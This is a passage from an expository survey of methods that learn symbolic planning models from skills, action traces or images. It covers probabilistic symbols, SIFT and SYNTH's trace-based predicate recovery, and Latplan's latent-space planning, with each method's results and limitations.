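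Konidaris and colleagues solve this by replacing sets with probabilities. An effect becomes a distribution that gives the likelihood of each end state. A precondition becomes a classifier that returns the probability that the option can start in a given state. If Z_{j−1} is now the distribution of states before step j, the probability that the agent can carry out the whole plan is

∏_j ∫ P(s ∈ I_{o_j}) Z_{j−1}(s) ds.

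Each integral is the chance that the next option can start, given that the earlier ones did. A small error at a boundary now lowers the plan's probability of success a little instead of ruling out the plan. Small risks still add up over a long plan. If each of 42 steps works 99% of the time, the plan works 66% of the time. At 95% per step, the plan works 12% of the time.

The strong condition now requires the same distribution over end states from every start, not just the same set of possible end states. The agent writes its rules in PPDDL, an extension of PDDL in which an action can have several outcomes with different probabilities. PPDDL has no probabilistic preconditions, so every action requires an extra fact, `notfailed`, to be true, and each action makes it false with the probability that the option could not start.

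### Learning a video game

Konidaris and colleagues tested the full method on the Treasure Game, a two-dimensional maze with ladders, doors, handles, a key and a lock. The agent must find the treasure and bring it back to the ladder where it started. The state is nine numbers, including the positions of the agent, the key and the treasure. The agent has nine options, such as going left until something blocks the way, climbing a ladder and jumping to the right.

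The agent collected data by running 40 sequences of 100 randomly chosen options. It divided the nine options into 39 partitions, grouped the nine variables into seven factors and created 30 symbols. From these it generated 345 rules. There are many more rules than partitions because one partition can start under many combinations of symbols.

Some of the learned numbers can be checked against the game. Pushing a handle works 80% of the time, and the probability in the learned rule is 79.5%. According to another rule, an agent that jumps left from a block in the middle of the maze lands on the ledge about 53% of the time and otherwise falls to the floor, which carries a larger penalty because the fall takes longer.

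The shortest solution uses 42options, or about 3,800 basic movements. A standard probabilistic planner took 181 milliseconds to plan. Konidaris and colleagues report planning times for this game but not how often the agent brought the treasure back when it carried out the plans.

Many of the 345 rules describe situations that cannot occur. The agent had seen only one open spot near the top of the screen, and it could always climb down the ladder there. Its classifier therefore learned to predict from height alone whether the agent can climb down, so the model includes rules for climbing down from places filled with solid concrete. These rules do no harm in this maze, because the agent can never be in those places. In a maze with an open ledge at the same height but no ladder there, the same classifier would cause plans to fail.

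### Learning from a robot's sensors

The second test used a real two-armed robot called Anathema Device, which had to move a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard. The robot could not open or close either container while it was holding the bottle. A switch controlled a light in the cupboard, and when the light was on, its glare kept the robot from seeing the bottle. The open cupboard door blocked access to the switch. These constraints came from the layout of the room and the limits of the robot, and nobody had programmed them into the skills.

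The robot's state consisted of its position in the room, its 12 arm joint angles and 15 numbers that summarised three-dimensional scans of the cupboard and the cooler. Later systems often use neural networks for this kind of compression. The data came from 167 skill executions, which the researchers chose by hand to cover the different situations evenly. Later methods let the robot choose. The robot learned 12 partitions, each of which gave one rule.

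The planner took 5 milliseconds to find a plan for moving the bottle to the cupboard and 4 milliseconds to find one for moving it back. In the first task, the robot started next to the cooler, where the bottle was. It opened the cooler but left the bottle inside, went to the cupboard, turned off the light and opened the door before going back for the bottle. The learned rules contain no symbol for "the bottle is in the cupboard". The skills never need one, because if the bottle is neither in the cooler nor in the robot's hand, it must be in the cupboard.

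Several of the rules are wrong. One gives driving from the cooler to the cupboard a 4% chance of turning off the light, because of a single recorded drive in which compressing the scan made the switch appear to have moved. If the robot had no skill for using the switch, a planner using this rule could plan to drive the robot back and forth until the light went off. The rules also give failure rates of 14% for turning the switch on and 24% for turning it off, which Konidaris and colleagues attribute to inaccurate generalisation. Another rule gives closing the cupboard a 24% chance of turning on the light, which they do not explain.

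The rules in the PPDDL file don't distinguish such errors from rare events that really happen. For example, the model correctly gives opening the cooler an 8% chance of failure, because in one of 13 attempts the robot pushed the lid so hard that it bounced shut. To tell this real failure from the imaginary switch, someone has to inspect the original scans or repeat the action many more times.

### What the proof leaves to the data

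The proof covers only the steps from the sets, or distributions, to the rules. In both experiments, the agent had to estimate the partitions, masks, initiation sets and effects, and any of these estimates can be wrong. Konidaris and colleagues give no counterpart to SAM's bound on the number of traces. A learned classifier can also be too permissive or too strict, while a SAM model can only be too strict.

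The method also assumes that the current state contains everything relevant. When the cupboard was closed, the robot could not see whether the bottle was inside, so the researchers gave it a simple memory that filled in hidden areas from the last scan in which they were visible. Without this memory, two situations that called for different plans would have looked identical.

### Skills with adjustable settings

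Each skill discussed so far can be run in only one way, but throwing a ball or turning a handle requires choosing an angle. There are infinitely many angles, and each might need its own effect symbol. *Learning Symbolic Representations for Planning with Parameterized Skills* (Ames, Thackston and Konidaris, 2018) avoids this by keeping, for each ordered pair of skills, only the setting of the first that gives the second the best chance of starting next. With n skills, the number of symbols needed is at most proportional to n².

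This is enough if the agent cares only whether the plan succeeds and if each result depends on the setting but not on the starting state. It can go wrong if a setting matters only later. For example, where a robot puts down a cup may make no difference to its next action but prevent the one after that.

The agent looks for the best settings by trying evenly spaced values. Ames and colleagues bound the resulting error by √d · K · Δ · n / 2. Here d is the number of adjustable quantities, K is the fastest rate at which the chance of success can change with the setting, Δ is the spacing between the values, and n is now the length of the plan. Longer plans and more sensitive skills therefore need more closely spaced values.

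Ames and colleagues had an agent fire 10,000 random shots in a game modelled on Angry Birds. The agent learned 16 symbols from these shots, and a planner using the symbols took 4.5 milliseconds to find a way to knock down all three walls. They also had a robot unlock a cabinet, take out a cup, place it in a coffee machine and press the button. The planner took 0.22 seconds to find these four steps, along with a range of suitable angles for turning the handle and for approaching the cup.

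### Symbols that work in a new place

The symbols in the Treasure Game apply to only one maze. If a symbol means "within these coordinates", moving a door makes it useless, and the agent has to start again. *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning* (James, Rosman and Konidaris) instead bases symbols on what the agent sees around it, so a symbol such as "standing above a ladder" means the same thing in every maze.

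Portable symbols alone are not enough for planning, because different places can look alike. In one example, a robot that leaves a dead end sometimes arrives at a junction with a window and sometimes at one without. Each dead end always leads to one particular junction, but the dead ends look the same, so the result appears random. James and colleagues therefore number the places in each new environment and attach the number to the symbol, as in dead-end(3). They prove that portable symbols with these numbers are sufficient for judging plans, provided the agent can also recognise the goal in the new environment's own coordinates.

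The agent keeps its rules from one environment to the next and only has to learn how the numbered places are connected. In ten levels of the Treasure Game, it needed about 1,600 recorded transitions for the first level, 900 after four levels and 700 after seven. James and colleagues counted a model as good enough when it gave known two-step plans an average success probability above 75%, which is a lenient standard for a game whose solution can take 42 steps.

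### When the skills are not fixed

An agent that learns a new skill may need new symbols. In *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015), the agent repeatedly learns skills, builds symbols for them, and then learns longer skills in the simpler world that the symbols describe. In *Option Discovery for Autonomous Generation of Symbolic Knowledge* (2022), an agent finds its own skills in the Treasure Game before building the model. The resulting model has 1,528 rules, compared with 345 for skills written by people, so the choice of skills affects the size of the model as well as its symbols.

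An agent can also learn symbols before it learns skills. *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a system that learns symbols from demonstrations of a task, uses them to divide the task into parts, and then learns a skill for each part.

*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025), the most direct recent successor, keeps the skills fixed but finds the symbols in a new way, using a large pretrained model, GPT-5, to propose predicates from camera images. The robot starts with no predicates and tries out its skills. Suppose it stacks one object on another successfully but fails on a second attempt, and the current planning model predicts success both times. The planning model must be missing a relevant fact, so the system shows GPT-5 the two situations and asks for a predicate that distinguishes them. The system keeps the new predicate only if it helps explain the recorded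 attempts as a whole. It also looks for successful and failed attempts whose effects appear the same.

These predicates have variables and readable names, unlike the numbered symbols of 2018. Yang and colleagues prove that once the system has resolved all such conflicts, its model agrees with every recorded success and failure. They also prove that the model's average error on new attempts approaches zero as data accumulates. This second result requires GPT-5 to judge correctly whether each predicate holds in each image, and in practice GPT-5 sometimes makes mistakes.

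In a simulated kitchen, SkillWrapper solved 74% of the easy problems and 40% of the hard ones, while a model written by a human expert solved 81% and 58%. SkillWrapper also recognised all ten impossible tasks. So did a version that tried skills at random, but it solved only 4% of the easy problems and none of the hard ones, so its model evidently allowed very few plans.

Yang and colleagues also tested a version that had to use the simulator's built-in predicates, which describe every state completely. It did about as well as SkillWrapper on the easy problems, but solved only 22% of the hard ones and recognised only 42% of the impossible tasks. A complete description of the world was therefore less useful to the planner than predicates chosen to explain when the robot's skills work.

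## Can hidden predicates be recovered from action sequences alone?

A program can recover the hidden predicates of most of the standard planning domains that researchers have tried, using nothing but action sequences, provided that each entry names every object the action involves. Unlike SAM or SkillWrapper, such a program never observes a state. Its whole input is a set of action traces such as:

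load(package1, truck1, depot), move(truck1, depot, shop), unload(package1, truck1, shop)

The program does not use the meanings of action names, so `a17` would work as well as `load`. Its only evidence is the order of the actions, such as a pattern in which loading and unloading a package always alternate. It is hard to find all the hidden facts behind such patterns, including facts about two or three objects at once, without adding some that are not true of the world.

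### Two earlier methods

The first successful program was LOCM (Learning Object-Centred Models), which Cresswell, McCluskey and West (2013) describe in *Acquiring planning domain models using LOCM*. LOCM sorts the objects into types and builds a state machine for each type, in which actions lead from one state to another. For any two consecutive actions on the same package, the state after the first must be the state before the second. If loading and unloading alternate, the package has two states. LOCM then looks for links between objects. The truck named when a package is unloaded is always the one named when it was loaded, so the "loaded" state must record which truck the package is in.

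LOCM is fast, and Cresswell and colleagues used it to build a working model of the card game Freecell from logs of a person playing. But it allows only one state machine per type, which is too few for some objects. In the Driverlog domain, a truck needs a driver, and loading can come before or after anything else that happens to the truck. LOCM therefore merges all the truck's states into one, and the resulting model lets a driver get out of the same truck twice in a row. *Generalised Domain Model Acquisition from Action Traces* (Cresswell and Gregory, 2011) introduced LOCM2, which can add a second machine that covers only driving, getting in and getting out. LOCM2 chooses the extra machines by heuristic search, and there is no proof of which domains it models correctly.

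In *Learning First-Order Symbolic Representations for Planning*, Bonet and Geffner (2019) looked for an exact method. Their input is a complete map of one small problem, with a point for every state and an arrow for every possible action. The points are unlabelled, and the arrows carry action names without arguments. The program searches for predicates, rules and objects that would generate exactly this map. It encodes the search as a large logical formula, and a satisfiability solver looks for true-or-false values that make the formula true. Any solution gives a planning model that fits the map. From the 27 states of the Towers of Hanoi with three discs and three pegs, the program learned a rule that also passed tests with four discs and with four pegs.

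This search takes a lot of computation. Each formula fixes the number of predicates, arguments and objects in advance, so a single map leads to between 6,390 and 37,800 formulas. Bonet and Geffner tried a tenth of them, for up to an hour each, and their largest map had 88 states. *Learning First-Order Representations for Planning from Black-Box States* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) uses a different kind of solver that needs at most ten runs per map. The solver still found no model within two hours for the 125-state map of a robot arm stacking four blocks. With three blocks, it found a model and proved that no simpler one fits the map's 22 states, but that model failed on larger problems.

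### How SIFT tests a guess

*Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2025) presents SIFT, which is about as fast as LOCM and comes with proofs. SIFT describes a domain by listing the actions that change each fact, rather than the usual list of facts that each action changes.

An action pattern is an action's name with some of its argument positions. In the truck domain, load[1,2] stands for the first and second arguments of load(p, t, x), the package and the truck. Only load and unload change in(package, truck), so load[1,2] and unload[1,2] together describe this predicate. Similarly, move[1,2] and move[1,3] describe the truck's position, since a move changes whether the truck is at the old place and whether it is at the new one.

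A feature is a guess about a hidden predicate, written as a pair f = (k, B), where k is the number of objects the predicate takes and B is a set of patterns that each pick out k positions. The guess is that the world has a fact f(o) about k objects o, and that the actions in B, with o in those positions, are the only ones that change it.

Each pattern in B also has a sign, which is 1 if the action makes the fact true and 0 if the action makes it false. SIFT doesn't know the signs, but it can tell when two of them must differ. Take all the steps in a trace that would change f(o). If a step with pattern a[t] comes directly before a step with pattern b[u] in this list, then

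sign(a[t]) ≠ sign(b[u]).

If the first action made the fact true, the second must have made it false, and vice versa. The feature is consistent with the traces if some choice of signs (whether each action makes the fact true or false) satisfies every such condition.

Gösgens and colleagues illustrate this with a four-step trace from a domain called Delivery, in which an agent carries objects around a grid. With simpler names, the trace is:

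pick(box, A), move(A, B), drop(box, B), pick(box, B)

One guess is that pick[1] and drop[1] change a fact about the box. The relevant steps are pick, drop and pick, so the two patterns must have opposite signs. This is possible, so the guess is not ruled out. The fact corresponds to "the agent is holding the box" if pick has sign 1, and to "the box is on the ground" if pick has sign 0. SIFT can use either.

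Another guess is that only pick[1] changes the fact. The relevant steps are then pick and pick, so pick[1] would need two different signs. This is impossible, so SIFT discards the guess.

The same trace is too short to rule out some other false guesses:

| Patterns in the guess | What the fact would mean | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| pick[2], drop[2] | this cell contains an object | the agent drops a second object in the same cell |
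| move[2] | the agent has entered this cell | the agent enters the same cell again |

A STRIPS rule for drop cannot express how the first of these facts changes, even though the fact may sound real. Dropping an object in a cell changes whether the cell contains one only if the cell was empty.

To run the test, SIFT gives one pattern the sign 1 and every pattern that must differ from it the opposite sign, and continues until all patterns have signs or two conditions clash. This is the same as colouring a graph with two colours, and it takes time proportional to the length of the traces.

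However, the number of guesses can be large. In Gripper, where a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms, the actions yield 14 patterns with two positions, which can form 2¹⁴ − 1 = 16,383 possible sets. Like LOCM, SIFT works out types, and it uses them to reduce this number. If an object appears in two argument positions, those positions have the same type, and a feature may only combine patterns whose types match. For Gripper, this leaves 12 two-object guesses to test.

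### From guesses to a planning model

Every surviving feature becomes a predicate, and the signs give the effects of each action. SIFT also uses the signs to fill in the states that the trace left out. In the example, "the agent is holding the box" is false at the start, true after the first pick and during the move, false after the drop, and true again at the end.

With these values, SIFT finds the preconditions much as SAM does. The agent must be holding the object before drop and not holding it before pick.

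Facts that never change, such as which cells in a grid are adjacent, need separate treatment because the test covers only changes. SIFT handles them by recording the combinations of arguments that occurred with each action, such as move(A, B). This works for the problem that produced the traces, but for a new grid someone has to specify which cells are adjacent.

### What SIFT assumes

SIFT assumes that an action can be taken only when each of its effects would change a fact from false to true or from true to false. Without this assumption, two picks in a row would prove nothing, because the second might have made true a fact that was already true.

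Any model can be rewritten to fit this assumption, by adding preconditions or splitting actions, but the recorded actions may still violate it. In the earlier example, loading a truck also switches on its warning lights, whether or not they are already on. SAM handles this because its input includes the state of the lights. Given two loadings in a row, SIFT would discard the correct guess about the lights and lose the predicate. If driving at night required the lights, the learned model would omit that requirement.

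The hidden rules must also be STRIPS rules over the objects named in the trace. If a truck can hold only one package, SIFT finds a fact, changed by load[2] and unload[2], that means the truck is full. If the truck can hold ten, two loadings in a row rule out that fact, and no other set of patterns can represent a count up to ten, so SIFT learns a model with no load limit. VSLAM would detect from a failed eleventh loading that something was missing, but SIFT learns only from actions that succeeded.

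### What the theorems promise

Gösgens and colleagues prove that SIFT is sound and complete in the following sense. Suppose that all the traces start from the same state of one problem, that they change every hidden predicate at least once, and that every fact in the problem is a precondition or effect of some recorded action. Then:

1. Every recorded sequence is possible in the learned model.
2. If a recorded sequence leads to a state in which an action from the traces is impossible, that action is also impossible there in the learned model.

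The second part depends on SIFT never discarding a true predicate. The real signs of a true predicate's patterns satisfy every condition the traces can produce, so a correct guess always passes the test. The preconditions SIFT learns therefore include the true ones.

This theorem covers only the states that the traces reach. On new problems, the learned model can be wrong if the traces have not ruled out every false guess, because a false guess can add preconditions that the real world does not have. For example, if no recorded trace enters a cell twice, the move[2] guess is not ruled out, and the learned model forbids the agent from returning to any cell it has entered.

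A second theorem shows that enough data removes all the false guesses. The actions have a limited number of arguments, so there are finitely many guesses, and for each false one, some set of traces refutes it. Together these sets form a finite set of traces from which SIFT learns a model equivalent to the true one, meaning that both permit exactly the same action sequences.

But nobody can tell in general when that point has come. A guess that has held for a million steps may be a real property of the domain, or the step that would refute it may not have occurred yet. Confirming the guess requires a proof that no sequence of actions, in a problem with any number of objects, violates it. Gösgens and colleagues write that proving this "may even be undecidable in general", which would mean that no algorithm could answer the question for every domain, but they have not shown that it is. SAM's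 bound gives a number of traces that is probably enough for problems from a given source, but SIFT has no such bound, so its users have to rely on tests.

The second theorem also needs more than plain action sequences. It uses extended traces, which indicate when two sequences pass through the same state, for example because both start there. This gives SIFT a second kind of condition. If two traces leave the same state, and the first step that changes f(o) has pattern a[t] in one and b[u] in the other, then f(o) had the same value before both steps, so the two patterns must have the same sign.

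### Fourteen domains

Gösgens and colleagues tested SIFT on 14 domains, including block stacking, package delivery, lifts and sliding tiles. For each domain, they generated five random action traces from one problem, used SIFT to learn a model from them, and tested the model on a larger problem. For example, they tested a model learned from an eight-tile puzzle on a fifteen-tile one. A model failed if it ruled out an action that had happened or permitted one that was impossible. They repeated the procedure 25 times.

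In twelve domains, the learned models passed every test. Trace length ranged from 25 actions for the Towers of Hanoi to 800 for a domain with keys and locks. A full run, including generating the data and testing the model, took between 17 seconds and 22 minutes.

The perfect scores are partly due to the experiment's design, since Gösgens and colleagues set the trace length to roughly the shortest that gave 100%. The experiment therefore measures how much data is enough. With one trace of that length instead of five, the score stayed at 100% in four of the twelve domains but fell to 36% in Delivery and 44% in a logistics domain with trucks and planes.

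SIFT can also learn from complete state maps like those that satisfiability-based methods use, except that the arrows must include each action's arguments. It processed the map of the eight-tile puzzle, with 181,440 states and 483,840 transitions, in a little over three hours. Satisfiability-based methods don't need the arguments, but they can handle only a few hundred states.

SIFT usually finds more predicates than the handwritten model contains. For the sliding tiles, the handwritten model has two changing predicates and SIFT's has 26. In Gripper, one extra predicate means that the robot is holding a ball in either gripper. In block stacking, another means that one of two blocks is directly on top of the other. These extra predicates are correct, and the model works with or without them, but they make the model harder to read.

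### Why Grid and Sokoban failed

SIFT's two failures were in Grid, where an agent uses keys to open locked cells, and Sokoban, where an agent pushes boxes around a maze. With traces of 10,000 actions, SIFT passed none of the tests in Grid and 4% in Sokoban.

Sokoban and Grid both have dead ends. An agent in Sokoban can push a box but not pull it, so a random agent soon gets boxes stuck and spends the rest of the trace in a small part of the state space. A longer trace then adds little new evidence, and false features remain. In Sokoban, 126 features remained on average, compared with three when SIFT had the full state map. In Grid, about 30 remained, compared with seven.

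Adding one action to each domain solved the problem. When the agent could also pull boxes, traces of 300 actions were enough for a perfect score in Sokoban. When it could relock cells, traces of 800 actions were enough in Grid. Both modified domains are among the twelve successes. SIFT also reached 100% on the original domains when it learned from about 10,000 transitions branching out from the starting state, instead of from long random walks.

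Gösgens and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in sampling rather than learning. That explains the difficulty with Sokoban, but they also report that no set of plain traces is enough for Grid. In any one trace, the agent opens each locked cell only once, from one neighbouring cell, so the trace cannot show that opening it from a different side would have led to the same state. Extended traces can show this, and so can plain traces in which the agent locks the cell again and reopens it from another side.

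Outside a simulator, it may be impossible to add an action or return to the starting state. For example, a robot that has jammed a box into a corner needs someone to reset the room.

### Why complete arguments are an unnatural input

SIFT needs traces that list every object an action involves, because a STRIPS action can change a fact only if all the objects in that fact are among the action's arguments. When a tile slides, for example, the trace must name the tile, its old position and its new one, even though a player only presses "up".

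SYNTH, an algorithm from Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner (2025), in *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States*, works out the missing arguments, but it has to observe the states. It looks for descriptions that always pick out exactly one object. For "up" in the sliding puzzle, it finds three:

1. the cell that has no tile in it
2. the cell above that cell
3. the tile in the cell above

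SYNTH builds each description one condition at a time and checks it against every recorded state where the agent used the action. If several objects fit in any of these states, SYNTH adds another condition. If no object fits, it drops the description. Once exactly one object fits in every state, SYNTH treats that object as an argument of the action and looks for the next. The resulting action rules go beyond plain STRIPS, and Jansen and colleagues call the extended language STRIPS+. It can be translated back into STRIPS by writing out the hidden arguments.

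In tests on the same kinds of domains, SYNTH learned a correct model every time from traces that contained about half of the usual arguments. However, a description can fit the training problem by accident. For example, "the room where the robot is not" identifies a single room when there are two rooms but not when there are three. This mistake does no harm in that domain because no rule uses the description. In one version of the sliding puzzle, SYNTH needed a five-by-five board to avoid descriptions that hold only on smaller boards.

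### Four versions of Delivery

SIFT recovers predicates when it is given the arguments, and SYNTH does the reverse. Gösgens and colleagues (2026) combine the two in SIFT+, which is given no facts about the state, and SYNTH+, which is given some. They use Delivery to show how much input each algorithm needs. In the table, c is a cell, o is an object, atP(o, c) gives an object's position, and hold(o) is true of the object that the agent is carrying.

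| Actions in the trace | What the agent must also observe | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| move(c, c′), pick(o, c), drop(o, c) | nothing | SIFT |
| move(c′), pick(o), drop() | nothing | SIFT+ |
| right(), up() and so on, pick(o), drop() | its own position, and which cells are next to each other | SYNTH+ |
| right(), up() and so on, pick(), drop() | the same, plus any object in its own cell | SYNTH+ |

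In the second version, a move names only the new cell. SIFT+ starts with a candidate fact, at(c), that is true of one cell at a time. Moving to a cell makes the fact true of that cell and false of the previous one. SIFT+ tests the candidate much as SIFT does, but also checks that the fact is never true of two cells at once.

Once SIFT+ has learned at(c), it can fill in the cell where each pick and drop took place. It learns hold(o) in the same way. Picking up an object o makes hold(o) true, and dropping makes it false for whichever object the agent was holding, so SIFT+ can fill in the object missing from drop(). With the cells and objects filled in, it can also learn where each object is lying.

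In the third version, no action takes a cell as an argument, so SYNTH+ has to be given the agent's position and the layout of the grid. It still learns atP and hold. In the fourth, pick() has no argument for the object picked up, so the agent must see what is in its own cell, and a cell may contain at most one object so that "the object here" is unambiguous. SYNTH+ has only hold left to learn.

The proofs for SIFT+ and SYNTH+ require extended traces and two further conditions. First, the agent must always be able to return to the starting state, which rules out dead ends. Second, the missing pieces must not depend on each other in a circle. For example, SIFT+ cannot begin if it needs a predicate to identify an argument and needs that argument to learn the predicate. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and SIFT+ also learned some domains with dead ends.

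SIFT+ learned a correct model in all 14 of its test domains from traces that contained about 55% of the usual arguments, and SYNTH+ did so in three harder domains, including the third version of Delivery. Gösgens and colleagues report no experiment with the fourth version. They removed only arguments that the algorithms should be able to work out, so the results confirm the theory but do not show how often real recordings would meet its conditions. Missing arguments also greatly increase the number of guesses to test. In Driverlog, SIFT+ tested about 1.5 million guesses of the new kind and took 31 hours to learn the model.

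All these algorithms assume that the traces contain no errors. A single wrong entry can make SIFT discard a true predicate. Gösgens and colleagues suggest discarding a candidate predicate only after several traces contradict it, but they have not tested this. Every trace must also name objects consistently, and many environments do not provide such names. Jansen and colleagues give the example of Atari-style video games, where the agent sees only coloured pixels and a single object can cover many of them.

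## Can a neural network discover symbols in raw sensor data?

A neural network can learn true-or-false symbols from unlabelled images, and a standard planner can then use them to solve puzzles given only as pictures. However, nothing guarantees that the plans work outside the learned model.

*Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2017) introduced Latplan, short for latent-space planner, which learns from pairs of images taken before and after an action. Latplan is given no names for objects, actions or facts, whereas SIFT needs the name of every object an action involves. The 2017 version could write PDDL only by turning each recorded transition into a separate action, so it needed a recording of every possible move. A 2021 paper with the same title, by Asai, Kajino and colleagues, describes a fuller version that learns general rules from a sample of moves.

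### From pixels to bits

One of Asai and colleagues' test problems is an 8-puzzle with handwritten digits as tiles. Each image is 42 by 42 pixels, and a 0 marks the empty cell. The puzzle has 362,880 arrangements and 967,680 possible moves, of which they sampled 5,000, about half a percent. They also used 5,000 moves for each of two versions of LightsOut, a grid of lights in which pressing one light switches it and its neighbours. They used 20,000 each for Blocksworld (stacking blocks), Sokoban and a 15-puzzle cut from a photograph.

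The first part of Latplan is an autoencoder. Its encoder network turns an image into a list of bits, and its decoder network turns the bits back into an image. Training adjusts both networks until the output looks like the input. The decoder receives only the bits, so the bits have to record where each tile is. Telling 362,880 arrangements apart takes at least 19 bits. Asai and colleagues tried lists of 50, 100 and 300 bits, because finding the shortest code is difficult and unnecessary.

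Neural networks learn through small adjustments, which don't work if a value can only jump between 0 and 1. During training, each bit is therefore a number in between:

z = sigmoid((l + noise) / τ),

where l is the encoder's output for that bit and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The "temperature" τ falls from 5 to 0.5 during training, which pushes z towards one end or the other. After training, Latplan drops the noise and sets the bit to 1 if l is positive and to 0 if it is negative.

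Each bit becomes a fact with a name like `z36`. Its grounding is the set of images for which the encoder sets that bit to 1, which may not match anything people have a word for.

### The symbol stability problem

The encoder may assign different bits to two photographs of the same situation. Asai and colleagues call this the symbol stability problem. It arises because the encoder has more bits than it needs. The decoder learns to ignore the spare ones, so a little noise can flip them without changing the reconstructed picture. The autoencoder's accuracy therefore does not reveal the problem.

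A planner compares states bit by bit, so it treats the two codes as different states. If ten bits vary freely, a single arrangement of tiles can have 1,024 codes, and the planner may search from each separately. It may also miss a solution. Suppose `z57` is a spare bit that happens to be 1 in the code for the goal photograph, and no learned action can set it to 1. The planner will then report that the puzzle has no solution, even if it reaches the right arrangement of tiles.

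Removing the noise after training solves part of the problem, because the same image file now always gets the same bits. For different images of the same state, Asai and colleagues changed the default value towards which training pulls each bit. If q is the probability that the bit is 1, and ε is the default probability, the training penalty is

q log(q/ε) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − ε)).

ε is usually set to 0.5. The penalty is then smallest at q = 0.5, so a bit that the decoder doesn't need takes the value 0 or 1 at random. With ε = 0.1, an unneeded bit stays near 0 unless the image gives strong evidence for a 1. This resembles the STRIPS convention that any fact not listed in a state is false.

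The new default helped only a little overall. In the planning tests described below, Latplan produced valid plans for 256 of 280 problems with the new default and 248 with the old one. The largest gain was in Sokoban (39 of 40 problems, up from 32), but results on the 15-puzzle got worse (32, down from 36).

### From bits to STRIPS rules

The next network groups the transitions into actions. It takes the bits from before and after a transition and assigns the transition one of up to 6,000 labels. Another network then predicts the "after" bits from the "before" bits and the label alone. This works only if the bits change in the same way in every transition with the same label.

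An unrestricted predicting network might learn effects that depend on the current state in complicated ways, and earlier attempts to translate such a network into PDDL produced files too large for planners. Asai and colleagues therefore restrict the network to adding a fixed list of numbers for each action, one per bit. Suppose 0 counts as −1 and 1 as +1, and a positive result means 1. Adding 3 then sets the bit to 1 whatever it was before, subtracting 3 sets it to 0, and adding 0.2 leaves it unchanged, but no number can turn 0 into 1 and also 1 into 0.

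Each action therefore always sets a given bit to 1, always sets it to 0, or never changes it. A STRIPS rule can express exactly these three effects. Latplan finds an action's effects by applying it to a state of all zeros and noting which bits become 1, then applying it to a state of all ones and noting which become 0.

The encoder and the rules are trained together, so the encoder can adapt its bits to suit the rules. The choice of bits determines how many rules are needed. Asai and colleagues give the example of eight states connected like the corners of a cube. Six actions describe every move between neighbouring corners when the bits are well chosen, but 18 are needed when the same codes are shuffled at random among the corners.

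An earlier version of Latplan found preconditions much as SAM does, by keeping every bit that had the same value in all recorded uses of an action. With learned bits, however, the true preconditions may not be a plain list of literals. For example, an action might be possible only when two bits differ. Neither bit then has a constant value, so the method misses the condition.

The final version adds a second copy of the effect network that runs backwards, predicting the state before an action from the state after it. If the backward rule always sets a bit to 1, that bit must have been 1 before the action, so it is a precondition. Training this network together with the encoder also pushes the bits towards a form in which plain preconditions are enough. In Blocksworld, the number of valid plans rose from 1 to 33 out of 40.

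### From rules to pictures

For the 8-puzzle, the resulting PDDL file has 1,665 actions and uses 225 of the 300 bits. A rule in such a file might require `z36` to be true and `z16` to be false, and then make `z60` true and `z87` false. On average, an action sets about 6 bits to true and 53 to false, though most of those 53 were already false. A handwritten model needs only one rule for each direction of movement, with variables for the tile and the cells. Written out for every tile and cell, these rules yield 192 grounded actions.

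To solve a puzzle, a user supplies one image of the scrambled tiles and one of the goal. The encoder turns both into bits, and a standard planner, Fast Downward, finds a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. The decoder then turns each state in the plan into an image, so that a person can follow the images to move the tiles.

Asai and colleagues generated 40 problems for each row of the table below. In the puzzles and Sokoban, the goal was 7 or 14 moves from the start (the hardest 8-puzzle takes 31 moves). In Blocksworld, they generated the goal by taking 7 or 14 random steps. A plan counts as valid if every picture shows a possible state and every step is a legal move.

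| Domain | Plans found | Valid | Valid and as short as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle, usual goal | 40 | 39 | 6 |
| 8-puzzle, random goals | 36 | 33 | 11 |
| 15-puzzle from a photograph | 40 | 32 | 32 |
| LightsOut | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| LightsOut, distorted images | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 34 | 33 | not measured |
| Sokoban | 40 | 39 | 38 |

These figures are for a search method that always finds the shortest plan in the learned model, so the long 8-puzzle plans are due to the model or the encoding, not the planner. When Asai and colleagues added visible noise to the start and goal images, the total number of valid plans fell from 256 to 238.

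The results also depend on the training settings. Asai and colleagues trained on each domain with 30 combinations of settings and reported the one that gave the most valid plans. In *Plausibility-Based Heuristics for Latent Space Classical Planning*, Takata and Fukunaga (2023) tried 60 combinations on 20 8-puzzle problems. Three gave a shortest plan for every problem, and 26 gave no valid plan. With one combination, the planner found a plan for all 20 problems, but every plan was invalid. A typical fault was a picture with two empty cells and a blurred digit that could be a 2, a 3 or a 6.

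Takata and Fukunaga point out that a user could not choose the settings this way. Checking the plans required a program with the puzzle's rules built in, and someone who has the rules doesn't need Latplan. The training loss, which measures how well the network fits the images, is not a reliable substitute. In Sokoban, the old default for the bits gave a better loss than the new one but produced fewer valid plans. Takata and Fukunaga's remedy is to search first through states whose decoded pictures have overall statistics similar to those of the goal image. This produced more valid plans in tile puzzles and the Towers of Hanoi.

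### What Latplan guarantees

The design of Latplan guarantees the form of the model, but its accuracy depends on training.

| Step | Guaranteed by the design | Dependent on training |
|---|---|---|
| Image to bits | One image always gets the same bits | Two images of the same state get the same bits, and different states get different ones |
| Effects | Each action sets, clears or keeps each bit | The rule predicts what really happens |
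| Preconditions | A plain list of literals | The rule permits an action exactly when it is possible |
| Planning | The plan is correct in the learned model | The plan works in the real puzzle |
| Bits to image | Nothing | The picture shows a state that can exist |

Even the second row has an exception. Training occasionally reverses the order of 0 and 1 for a bit, and an action may then flip that bit. Latplan detects this and splits the action in two, but the number of copies doubles with each such bit. One Sokoban model grew from 1,115 actions to more than 47,000.

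Asai and colleagues also show that if training reached the true distribution of image pairs, Latplan would never produce an impossible picture or move, but they acknowledge that training does not reach that distribution in practice. In the learned 8-puzzle that Takata and Fukunaga examined, some states had more than 100 possible actions, while a real 8-puzzle never has more than four.

### Where Latplan stops working

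Latplan's facts have no variables, so a model learned with four blocks must be retrained from scratch to handle a fifth. Latplan also fails if the digits in a new image are rotated or in different handwriting.

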